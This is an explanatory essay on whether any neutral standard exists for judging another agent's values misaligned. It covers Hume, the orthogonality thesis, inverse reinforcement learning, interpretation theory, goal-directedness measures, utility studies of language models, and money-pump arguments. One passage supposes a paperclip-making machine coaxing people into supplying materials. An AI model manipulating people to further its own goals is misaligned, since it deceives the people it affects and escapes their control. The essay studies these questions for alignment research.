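# Is There a Neutral Standard for Calling Another Agent's Values Misaligned?

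## What it means to judge another agent's values

Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) call an agent's values misaligned when they differ in some way that matters from the values somebody wants the agent to have. The word is recent and used mostly about machines, but people have always found fault with what others want, and moral philosophers have long disagreed about what such a judgement means. Someone who calls another's values wrong may have found a mistake that anybody could in principle recognise, or the two may simply want different things. Telling these cases apart seems to require a neutral standard, meaning a standard for judging values that does not rest on either party's values.

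The paperclip maximiser, a standard example in this literature, is an imagined, highly capable agent that wants only for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it and a human both want the same ten thousand tonnes of steel. The human plans to build a bridge, and the maximiser plans to make about ten billion paperclips, at a gram each. Each agrees that the other's plan would work. But the human calls the maximiser misaligned because its plan puts paperclips above people who need to cross a river, and the maximiser calls the human misaligned because the bridge would leave the world with ten billion fewer paperclips. Has either of them found a mistake?

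### Ends, means and Hume's finger

This section uses "agent" loosely, to mean anything whose behaviour an observer can usefully explain by what it wants and believes. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, a paper on the motivations an intelligent system could have, uses a similarly informal test, under which something has goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine makes ice cream wherever it is put, making ice cream is presumably one of its goals. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, holds that AI systems have no inherent values, only objectives that people program into them. He may be right, but AI systems can still be agents in this loose sense, because a programmed objective can explain behaviour as well as an inherent one.

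An agent's values are what it wants for its own sake. The maximiser also wants steel and electricity, but only as means. A utility function represents an agent's values by giving each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the maximiser the number is the count of paperclips, so the bridge scores zero and the other plan scores ten billion. The human's function might give one to the bridge and zero to the paperclips. Doubling every number in a utility function changes none of the agent's choices, so the size of the numbers can't be compared between agents. The two functions therefore show only that the human and the maximiser rank the plans in opposite orders, not that the maximiser cares ten billion times as much.

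We can look for a fault in an agent's means or in its ends. Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to whatever ends one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives an example of failing at this, borrowed from the philosopher John Broome. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that the open window is the only way out, and he intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. An observer can see that something has gone wrong without caring whether he lives. Substantive irrationality is a fault in an agent's ends, even when those ends are consistent and the agent pursues them well. In the case of the steel, neither the human nor the maximiser has chosen bad means. If the maximiser is making a mistake, it must be about ends, and philosophers disagree about whether such mistakes exist.

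The classic denial comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". Hume argued that an idea is true or false depending on whether it agrees with what it represents. A passion represents nothing, so it cannot be false. His anger, he says, no more refers to something else than does his being thirsty or more than five feet tall. A passion can therefore be unreasonable only through an accompanying judgement, when the person wrongly believes that something exists or chooses means that won't achieve the end. Even then, Hume adds, the fault strictly lies in the judgement. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once someone convinces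 him that it isn't.

On this view, the maximiser has made no error, since it has no false beliefs about steel. The human has made no error either, so Hume's argument gives neither of them grounds to criticise the other's values.

It is less certain how much the argument proves. Readers often take Hume to mean that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers now read him more radically, as denying that any desire, intention or action can go against reason, even when someone fails to take the means to their own ends. On this reading, the man on the windowsill is a problem for Hume. The man has no false belief, so Hume must say either that such a man is impossible or that he is not irrational. Anyone who finds both answers incredible has accepted that there can be a practical fault that is not a false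 belief. This does not show that ends can be faulty, but it does mean that the fact that desires represent nothing is not enough to rule out faulty ends.

### Misaligned with whom?

A claim that an agent is misaligned is incomplete until one names the evaluator, the agent who passes the judgement, just as "taller than" is incomplete without a second person. LaCroix writes that to ask whether a system is aligned, one has to understand for whom, to what degree and according to what standard. He calls alignment a "relational and evaluative judgment".

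Unlike a difference in height, misalignment can run both ways. If Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is not taller than Ann, but each can be misaligned by the other's standard, as happens over the steel. An evaluator may compare the agent's values with her own or with the values she wants the agent to have. For example, a gambler who has never cared about balanced books may want an accountant who does, and he would judge an accountant who shared his taste for risk to be misaligned.

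Misalignment can be a matter of fact even if it is a relation between two agents' values. Once both agents are specified, the maximiser can agree that its values differ from the human's in ways that matter to the human, and a third party could check this. But the difference alone doesn't show that either agent's values are mistaken. That conclusion needs a further premise, which a neutral standard would supply.

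Current definitions of misalignment are not meant to supply a neutral standard. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects three from the philosophical literature on AI risk. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective". Joe Carlsmith speaks of unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Leonard Dung counts a model as aligned if its goals match those its designers want it to have, and as misaligned otherwise. Thorstad observes that all three define misalignment as goals or behaviour that are unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. Industry usage is similar. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes misalignment as behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent".

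These definitions refer to different humans, though, and whether a system counts as misaligned can depend on which humans are meant. A model that does exactly what its designers want, when they want to defraud the public, is aligned by Dung's definition but presumably undesirable from most human perspectives. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, says misaligned systems have goals that conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly", but those groups can want incompatible things. LaCroix includes such conflicts in his account, arguing that a system may perform almost perfectly and hide nothing, yet still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of another.

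People who build machines are entitled to judge them by a human standard and ask whether they serve people. But that standard cannot settle the argument over the steel, because a paperclip maximiser that built its own machines could do the same. It could replace "human" with "paperclip" in Ngo and Bales's definition and call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a paperclip perspective.

The definitions also give little guidance on how large a difference in values must be to count as misalignment. Thorstad points out that a system that valued humans' drinking green tea only slightly too much would have an undesirable goal and so count as misaligned. By that measure, nearly all agents are misaligned with one another, including spouses. Adding the qualification "in a way that matters to the evaluator" keeps the word useful but brings in the evaluator's values a second time.

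*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) defines misalignment without a human reference point. In a single area of concern, a population's misalignment is the probability that two agents picked at random hold incompatible goals. Each agent has at most one goal per area, and a conflict function gives every pair of goals a number from 0 to 1. To combine areas, the paper multiplies the misalignment in each by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights, which run from 0 if an agent doesn't care about the area to 1 if it cares as much as it can. Suppose the two plans for the steel conflict completely, the maximiser's weight is 1, and the human, who has other bridges, has a weight of 0.25. The geometric mean is √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5, so the conflict counts for half of what it would if both cared fully. Because the weighting is the same whichever agent is listed first, the result measures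 how much the two agents conflict but not which of them is in the wrong.

### What intelligence leaves open

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) argues against relying on intelligence to provide a standard for values. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An agent clever enough to run a steel industry might therefore never conclude that paperclips are not worth the effort. Bostrom allows some marginal exceptions. A very dim system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

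In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky argues from a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many. They would have to answer ordinary factual questions, such as how many paperclips a policy would yield and which policy would yield more. An agent that simply wanted paperclips would answer the same questions without being paid. The weak form of the thesis is that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted or handicapped, and can be as good at its goal as the goal allows. Some goals can't be achieved by any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

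All of this depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom restricts it to "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is roughly instrumental rationality. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it in what he calls a "normatively thicker" sense, in which certain preferences are irrational however well the agent pursues them. He takes no stand on whether they are right. Even if there are objective moral facts that move every fully rational agent who grasps them, an agent could plan very well and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

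The thesis is therefore weaker than its reputation suggests. It means we can't infer from an agent's brilliance that its values are in order. But it doesn't show that the maximiser's values are as good as anyone's, and Yudkowsky says outright that it isn't a claim of moral relativism. He is impatient with definitions that also require an agent's ends to be reasonable, arguing that if an agent can build Dyson spheres (vast structures for collecting a star's energy), it hardly matters whether anyone calls its ends reasonable. That is a fair reply to someone worried about what the agent will do, but it doesn't address whether the agent has made a mistake.

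### Three tests

People who ask for a neutral standard tend to want several things at once, which are separated below into three tests. This is a working division for assessing the later cases, not a standard list from the literature.

People want a neutral standard to produce agreement, meaning that everyone who applies it to the same facts should get the same result. Counting paperclips does this well, since the human and the maximiser will reach the same total for the same warehouse. But only someone with the maximiser's values would choose that total as the measure of a good plan, so the count fails on independence, the requirement that one can choose the standard without relying on either party's values. Counting people who get across the river also fails on independence, because choosing that count relies on the human's values. Strictly, "neutral" means independent. Independence is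 easy to confuse with agreement because an exact measurement looks impartial whatever the reason for choosing it.

A standard could always give the same answer and favour nobody's values, yet give no one a reason to follow it. An example is the rule that the right values belong to whichever party comes first in the alphabet, provided that the human did not choose the rule knowing that the human would come first. The remaining test is therefore whether a standard gives both parties a reason to comply. A binding standard gives the agent being judged such a reason whatever that agent wants.

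*Structural Rationality*, by Kiesewetter and Worsnip, gives a more serious example. Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal thinks Ravi has good reasons for the second belief, an anarcho-capitalist thinks he has good reasons for the first, and a political agnostic has no view. All three can agree that the two beliefs do not fit together. This criticism meets the test of agreement and, it seems, the test of independence. Whether Ravi has any reason to be coherent is a separate question, which Kiesewetter and Worsnip treat as open.

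Reasons are the hardest part because philosophers disagree about where they come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. He ought to press it if reasons come from an agent's desires, but presumably not if they come from what has value independently of anyone's desires, even though his attitudes are perfectly coherent. On the desire-based view, no standard can be binding on the maximiser, since all its reasons come from its desire for paperclips. The value-based view allows such a standard, but someone then has to say what has independent value. The human and the maximiser may well give different answers, and it is hard to show that the human's answer does not simply express the human's values. The tests conflict here, and this conflict causes much of the difficulty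 in the later cases.

An agent can also have a reason to do something without being moved by it. A patient may have every reason to take her medicine and still refuse to listen, so even if no argument would move the maximiser, that would not by itself show that it had no reason to change. Someone might respond by giving up on reasons and using a standard that only detects faults, as a ruler can show that a plank is short without giving anyone a reason to replace it. That position is coherent, but it would allow the maximiser to accept the verdict in full and carry on as before.

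All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the other agent's values. Usually it has to infer them from what the other agent does.

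## One record of behaviour, several sets of values

A café offers Mei tea or coffee every morning, and she always takes the tea. The most obvious explanation is that she wants tea and is good at getting what she wants. Her choices would be the same if she wanted coffee but always took the drink she wanted less, or if she wanted neither and took the tea automatically, out of habit. A thousand more mornings of tea wouldn't favour any of these explanations, because all of them predict tea every time.

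Few people would take the perfectly bad chooser seriously, but it is less clear what justifies dismissing her. An evaluator must know what Mei's values are before calling them mistaken. If the evaluator can identify them only by relying on their own values, the resulting judgement is not neutral.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) gave this problem a mathematical form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods meant to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. A reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. It is much like a utility function, but for single steps.

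Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, describes what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy, p(R) = π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The observer has to infer p and R from the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy. No real observer knows that much, but the assumption makes their result stronger because it means that further observation could not help.

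Mei's policy is simply to take the tea, and each reading is a different way of producing it:

| Reading | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chooser who wants tea | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward |
| Perfectly bad chooser who wants coffee | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward |
| Creature of habit who wants neither | 0 | 0 | Takes the tea whatever the rewards are |

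Many more sets of values fit the same behaviour. The creature of habit's planner ignores the rewards, so we could write any numbers in that row and she would still take the tea. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same trick to prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function and any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the policy. As they say, the proof is trivial, but it means that behaviour alone can't rule out anything a person might want.

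Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had noticed a milder version of the problem in 2000, in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning. If every option has a reward of zero, every choice is optimal, so a reward of zero fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the person chooses well. Given that assumption, a fairly natural solution is to look for the reward function under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In Mei's case, that would favour the conclusion that Mei wants tea rather than nothing. The solution fails without the assumption, because someone who wants coffee and chooses as badly as possible would also take the tea.

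This uncertainty makes it harder to help someone. Suppose Mei is ill and a robot has to bring her a drink, and the wrong one lowers her satisfaction by one unit. If the robot can't tell whether she is a good chooser who wants tea or a bad one who wants coffee, it is safest tossing a coin, which gives an expected loss of a half in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann carry over a general result that, whatever a machine does, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

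### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem all the time, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann devote most of their paper to arguing that we can't reject the perfectly bad chooser in the same way, as a needlessly complicated explanation.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest description of a person's policy, meaning everything she would ever do, takes a million bits. No planner and reward that fit this policy can be much shorter, because applying the planner to the reward recovers the policy. But some very strange pairs can be built from the policy with only a few extra bits. One is the creature of habit, with a reward of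 zero and a planner that just outputs the policy. Another has a flawless planner and a reward function that gives one point to whatever the person actually does and nothing to any alternative. Reversing both signs gives a person who hates everything she does and always chooses what she hates most. Each pair might take a million and one hundred bits, which is close to the minimum.

The pair that most people would accept as the truth about a human being is probably longer, because it has to record which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of somebody's values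 and biases would need to include such details. An observer can't simply infer them from the policy, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and one person's view of what is rational can change under questioning. If the details take another fifty thousand bits, an observer who follows Occam's razor will choose the strange pairs.

This part of the argument is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human irrationality. The result about reversed signs is firmer. Whatever the true planner and true reward are, putting a minus sign in front of both leaves the behaviour unchanged and lengthens the description by a few bits at most. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

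Both results depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language that encodes the correct pair as the single character 0, which would make it the simplest pair. But the designer would already have to know which pair is correct.

Another objection is that something must produce Mei's million bits of behaviour. If her brain contains something like wants and something like a planner, the shortest program for her policy may well simulate both, in which case even the creature of habit has Mei's real values inside her. That is plausible, but it requires the observer to examine Mei's brain as well as her behaviour. An observer who found a quantity in her brain that was high for tea and low for coffee would still have to decide whether it measured desire or aversion. The usual way to decide is to assume that people's brains generally steer them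 towards what they want.

### Mistake or odd taste

The man who sits singing on the windowsill of a burning hotel was irrational because the example stipulated that he intended to live. A passer-by who isn't told this can't tell whether the man is failing to save his life or succeeding in a wish to die singing. "Irrational" and "rational with odd values" can describe the same behaviour, so an observer has to assume something beyond the behaviour to choose between them. Likewise, the paperclip maximiser might in principle be an incompetent bridge-builder that keeps turning its steel into paperclips by mistake.

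Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely judge one another to be irrational, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Their agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are independent of the people who hold them, because creatures with similar brains and upbringings would tend to agree whether or not a maximiser had any reason to.

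The paper also presents the result as an instance of Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison seems loose, because whether Mei wants coffee is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it from her behaviour. Some of the extra assumptions could also be ordinary facts about how minds develop. For example, one might argue that animals which reliably avoided what they wanted would have died out. But this argument only works if animals want roughly what helps them to survive and reproduce, and Armstrong and Mindermann reply that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

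In practice, researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often and make errors at random. On that assumption, Mei wants tea. But many human errors are systematic. Suppose a man resolves before every trip to the supermarket not to buy biscuits, then buys them anyway. A researcher who assumes his errors are random will treat each purchase as further evidence that he wants biscuits.

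Asking him would not settle the question, because his answer is also part of his behaviour. The observer still has to decide whether he is reporting his wants accurately, deceiving himself or trying to make a good impression.

### Does charity import the interpreter's values?

Philosophers of language worked on this problem well before computer scientists did. In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how anyone could understand a speaker whose language and beliefs are both unknown. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what the sentences mean, and vice versa. Davidson's answer, the principle of charity, was to start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards.

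David Lewis extended the question to desires in a 1974 paper, "Radical Interpretation". His interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis required Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. He also required them to be roughly the ones Karl ought to have, or the ones the interpreter would have had in Karl's place.

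The demand for good reasons excludes the perfectly bad chooser, whose desire for coffee never gives her a reason for what she does. It doesn't seem to favour anyone's values, since humans and a maximiser could use it equally well to interpret each other. A follower of Davidson could go further and deny that it is an assumption about Mei at all. If everything an agent did defeated its supposed desire, it would not have that desire, just as a chess piece that moves only along ranks and files is not a bishop. On this view, Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair rests on a misuse of the word "want".

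This is a good reply to the reversed pair, but it doesn't help much with ordinary cases. Consider a man who smokes every day, buys nicotine patches, says he wants to stop and then lights another cigarette. He may want to stop and keep failing, or he may want to smoke and also want his family to think he is trying. Under either explanation he has reasons for most of what he does, but which of his actions count as mistakes depends on the explanation.

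Lewis's requirement that Karl should want roughly what he ought to want might break the tie, but it imports the interpreter's values. Lewis accepted this openly, since an interpreter can rely only on their own opinion of what Karl ought to want. A human watching the maximiser collect steel would look first for a human motive, such as profit. A maximiser watching humans build a bridge might suppose they wanted a better route for deliveries of wire. More evidence could correct them both. The human would eventually notice, for instance, that the maximiser never sold a paperclip at any price. But where the evidence is thin, this kind of charity makes other agents' values look like the interpreter's own, which is a serious drawback in a method for detecting misalignment.

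Interpreting Karl by what one would have wanted in his place is less parochial, because it accounts for his different life. This works reasonably well between humans, but it isn't obvious what it would mean for a human to have been in the maximiser's place without becoming the maximiser.

### Agents as whatever is best predicted as one

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a more relaxed view. In what he called the intentional stance, an observer treats a thing as an agent with beliefs and desires and predicts that it will act sensibly given them. Dennett held that if this predicts the thing's behaviour well, it has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

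In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) adapts Dennett's thermostat example to an ordinary machine that makes paperclips. One could say the machine "wants" to bend wire when it "believes" wire is coming in, but there is little reason to, because it has only one way of getting what it supposedly wants. If the wire arrives at the wrong angle, it makes no paperclips. A more capable machine might sense when its wire is running low and find more, guard its power supply and experiment with new designs. Petersen argues that, as its abilities grow, the machine at some point really does want to make paperclips, at the latest when it can coax people into supplying raw materials.

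It may still be uncertain exactly what an agent wants. Petersen discusses the well-known example of a frog that snaps at a small metal ball flying past. The frog may have mistaken the ball for a fly, or for food, or it may have been responding to a small dark moving thing, in which case it made no mistake. Following Dennett, Petersen doubts there is a determinate answer. But if the frog also needed a signal from an infrared sensor before snapping, "small dark moving thing" would no longer explain its behaviour, and each further sense or skill would rule out more candidates. Dennett wrote that in rich enough systems a unique interpretation is "practically (but never in principle) dictated". Mei may want tea, or something hot, or a little caffeine, and an observer would learn a good deal about which from a week in which she was given iced tea and decaffeinated tea.

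A record of a woman choosing tea would not reveal whether she likes tea or wants coffee and always chooses wrongly, since both hypotheses make the same predictions. Dennett could say that there is no further fact to discover. Many people will feel that this leaves something out, because a woman who took tea under a compulsion and secretly longed for coffee would be worse off than one who liked tea. Presumably the longing would show somewhere, in a sigh or an unguarded remark. But a sigh is only evidence of longing if people who sigh like that tend to want what they don't have, so the observer is again making assumptions about planners.

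### Systems that fail to count

Calling something an optimiser is uninformative if every agent perfectly optimises some reward function. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a measure on which a system can score low. They take a candidate utility function and model how agents at every level of competence would behave if they pursued it but were otherwise as random as possible. A system's goal-directedness is how much better the best of these models predicts its behaviour than random guessing does.

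They illustrate the measure with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese equally likely to be on either side. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model predicts this rate, and its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores zero for every goal, including cheese. A system also scores zero for any goal that its actions cannot affect, such as the result of yesterday's football match.

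The measure can also improve on the original record of Mei's mornings if the café puts the tea on the left or the right at random. If Mei always reaches left out of habit, she gets tea half the time and scores zero for tea, whereas she scores 0.69 if she follows the tea. A more elaborate habit of reaching for the tea wherever it is would be hard to distinguish from wanting tea, and Dennett would not try to distinguish them.

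This experiment doesn't rule out the perfectly bad chooser, because she follows the tea too. MacDermott and colleagues point out in a footnote that a policy that does as badly as possible by a utility function scores just as highly as one that does as well as possible, since both are unlikely to be accidents. They suggest that one could count any performance worse than random as negative, which would rule her out. Most people would happily agree to that, but it is a decision about what to call pursuing a goal, and it can't be inferred from the mouse's movements.

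### Fitting a utility function to language models

Some utility function trivially fits any record of choices, since one can always assign a point to whatever the agent did. Such a function is as long as the record and does not predict later choices. A more substantive claim is that a compact function fitted to some of an agent's choices predicts choices that were not used to fit it. Researchers have recently tested this claim on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with mixed results.

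Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked in both orders and pooled the answers. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they queried a selection, chosen to be informative, and fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

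P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time. The formula assumes that higher utility makes an outcome more likely to be chosen. Reverse every μ and suppose that models avoid what they want, and the predictions are identical. So even a perfect fit would show that the choices are orderly, and the assumption would still have to supply their direction.

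Larger models' choices were very consistent. Mazeika and colleagues looked for triples in which a model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would make a quarter of all triples circular, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Utilities fitted to a model's choices also predicted its held-out choices better when the model was larger. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Simple predictors trained on the models' internal activity could recover much of the ranking, which is some evidence that the models represent it internally. For two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rankings also stayed stable when the researchers changed the language, the wording or the labels on the options.

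The paper's best-known finding is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues estimated this by fitting a curve, U = a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country and comparing the curves, rather than by asking the model about the trade directly. Critics writing online in 2025 thought this inferred too much from answers of "A" or "B". They also pointed out that many answers depended on which option came first, and one reported that GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker when the question was reworded. Pooling both orders addresses part of this criticism, since a model that always says "A" when it is indifferent will come out at 50%. But the model may still have understood a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*,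 raised a related concern about whether surveys of models' cultural values measured the models or reflected the survey design, and found significant limitations in the surveys.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the claim of coherence more strictly. They turned outcomes from the earlier study into ladders of seven versions each, ordered from least to most desirable. If a model prefers an outcome to a fixed alternative, that preference should not weaken as the outcome improves. They compared 100 ladders with 30 alternatives each, asking every question 20 times, and measured how often a model's preference never weakened from the worst version to the best. The average over 16 model configurations was 59.5%, and the highest was 80.1%. When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time, so the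 researchers were judging the models by the models' own ranking.

The 59.5% figure overstates how chaotic the models are, because one small dip is enough to fail. Ajayi and colleagues found that a curve that never falls still fitted the results closely, and that a version's place on the ladder helped to predict choices they had held back. Models' choices therefore have a real but rough order. The study gives less support to the claim that coherence grows with scale. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Switching reasoning on raised all three scores, but the middle model still scored highest.

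An orderly ranking might also influence nothing except the answers from which researchers infer it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then gave the models writing tasks, including essays and translations, and told them that if their work won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was for, and preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

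The models could do better, since the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to try hard. The models also weren't indifferent to what the sponsor would fund. Their work got worse when the cause was plainly harmful, although training had probably taught them to avoid such causes. The natural conclusion is that the models don't want the outcomes they rank highly, at least not in the way that a person who wants something will work for it. But a reader of Armstrong and Mindermann could say that the models do want those outcomes and have a planner that fails to connect good writing with getting them.

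*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) rules out one version of that excuse. It compares preferences fitted to models' answers with what the models do in the final round of economic games, where poor foresight can't explain a mismatch because there are no later moves to plan for. Predictions based on the fitted preferences were still wrong, most consistently about how much money the models themselves would end up with.

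## A trader with circular preferences: what consistency can rule out

A trader owns a painting, A, and a dealer owns two others, B and C. The trader prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dealer offers her C in exchange for A and a dollar, and she likes C enough to agree. She then pays a dollar to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. She now has the painting she started with and three dollars less. Her preferences haven't changed, so the dealer can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

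Each preference in such a cycle can look reasonable by itself. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who could be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He thinks one step up in rank is worth $500, so he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But he doesn't think two steps are worth $1,000, so he prefers assistant to full. A dean who charges him $20 for each change of contract makes $60 every time he completes the cycle.

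### Worse off by her own lights

The trader has ended up with A alone, though she would rather have A and three more dollars. The dealer can see that something has gone wrong by considering only the trader's own preferences, without having any opinion about the paintings.

The same criticism would work just as well on a paperclip maximiser. Suppose one had circular preferences among three steelworks and gave up a thousand paperclips for each exchange. After three exchanges it would have the steelworks it started with and three thousand fewer paperclips. A human who thought paperclips worthless could point this out, and the maximiser would have to agree that it had done badly. The criticism therefore seems to pass the tests of agreement and independence. No one has found a criticism of the maximiser's plan for the steel that passes both.

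To be consistent, a trader who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A must give up at least one of these preferences, but consistency doesn't determine which. If she stops preferring C to A, she is left with the ranking A, B, C. Dropping her preference for A over B leaves B, C, A, and dropping her preference for B over C leaves C, A, B. All three rankings are consistent. If C is a forgery and A is the only portrait of her mother, she may have good reason to rank A first, but that reason doesn't come from consistency.

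The pump also works only if the trader doesn't look ahead. If she knows that the dealer plans exactly three offers, she can work backwards. She would accept the last swap, from B to A, so if she accepted the second, she would end up with A and three dollars poorer. She would rather stop at C, having paid one dollar. So she makes the first swap and refuses the second, and she hasn't been exploited, because she prefers C to A.

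Gustafsson accepts this objection and designs a pump that works on people who look ahead. In a version with our paintings, the dealer announces his whole plan on Monday. The trader can pay him a dollar that day to leave her alone with A. If she doesn't, he will offer her B for A on Tuesday, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her C for A on Wednesday. Both trades are free, and he leaves as soon as she accepts any offer. The table is easiest to read from the bottom.

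| Offer | Result if she accepts | What she expects to end up with if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: pay a dollar and keep A | A, a dollar poorer | B | Accept |
| Tuesday: swap A for B | B | C | Accept |
| Wednesday: swap A for C | C | A | Accept |

She pays on Monday because she correctly expects that she would otherwise swap A for B, and she prefers A to B by more than a dollar. Yet she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of such offers could cost her more than a million dollars.

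The trader might reply that she will never meet such a dealer. Gustafsson answers that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck, so the dealer need only be possible. That may be right about rationality, but a dealer who is only possible is weaker support for the claim that she is worse off by her own standards. If no dealer ever comes, she loses nothing by having circular preferences, while sorting them out might take her an afternoon.

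She might also resolve on Monday to refuse every offer and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that on Wednesday she would still prefer C to A, so she would have to act against her own preference. If she instead changed her preferences to fit the plan, they would no longer be circular. The dealer wouldn't get his dollar, but the argument that her original preferences were faulty would still stand.

### What the axioms allow

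Circular preferences are only one kind of inconsistency. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a fuller account, using preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome is a lottery with one entry. They showed that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms, which Thornley (2023) sets out in *There are no coherence theorems*.

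| Axiom | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | Someone cannot compare two careers, and a small pay rise in either makes no difference |
| Transitivity | An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z | The trader with three paintings |
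| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come with the same added chance of Z | Someone wants certainty when it is on offer but takes bigger risks when it isn't |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and Y to some other such gamble | Someone wants a second chocolate bar but would not accept any risk of death for it, however small |

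The expected utility of a lottery is an average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = Σ p(o) × u(o).

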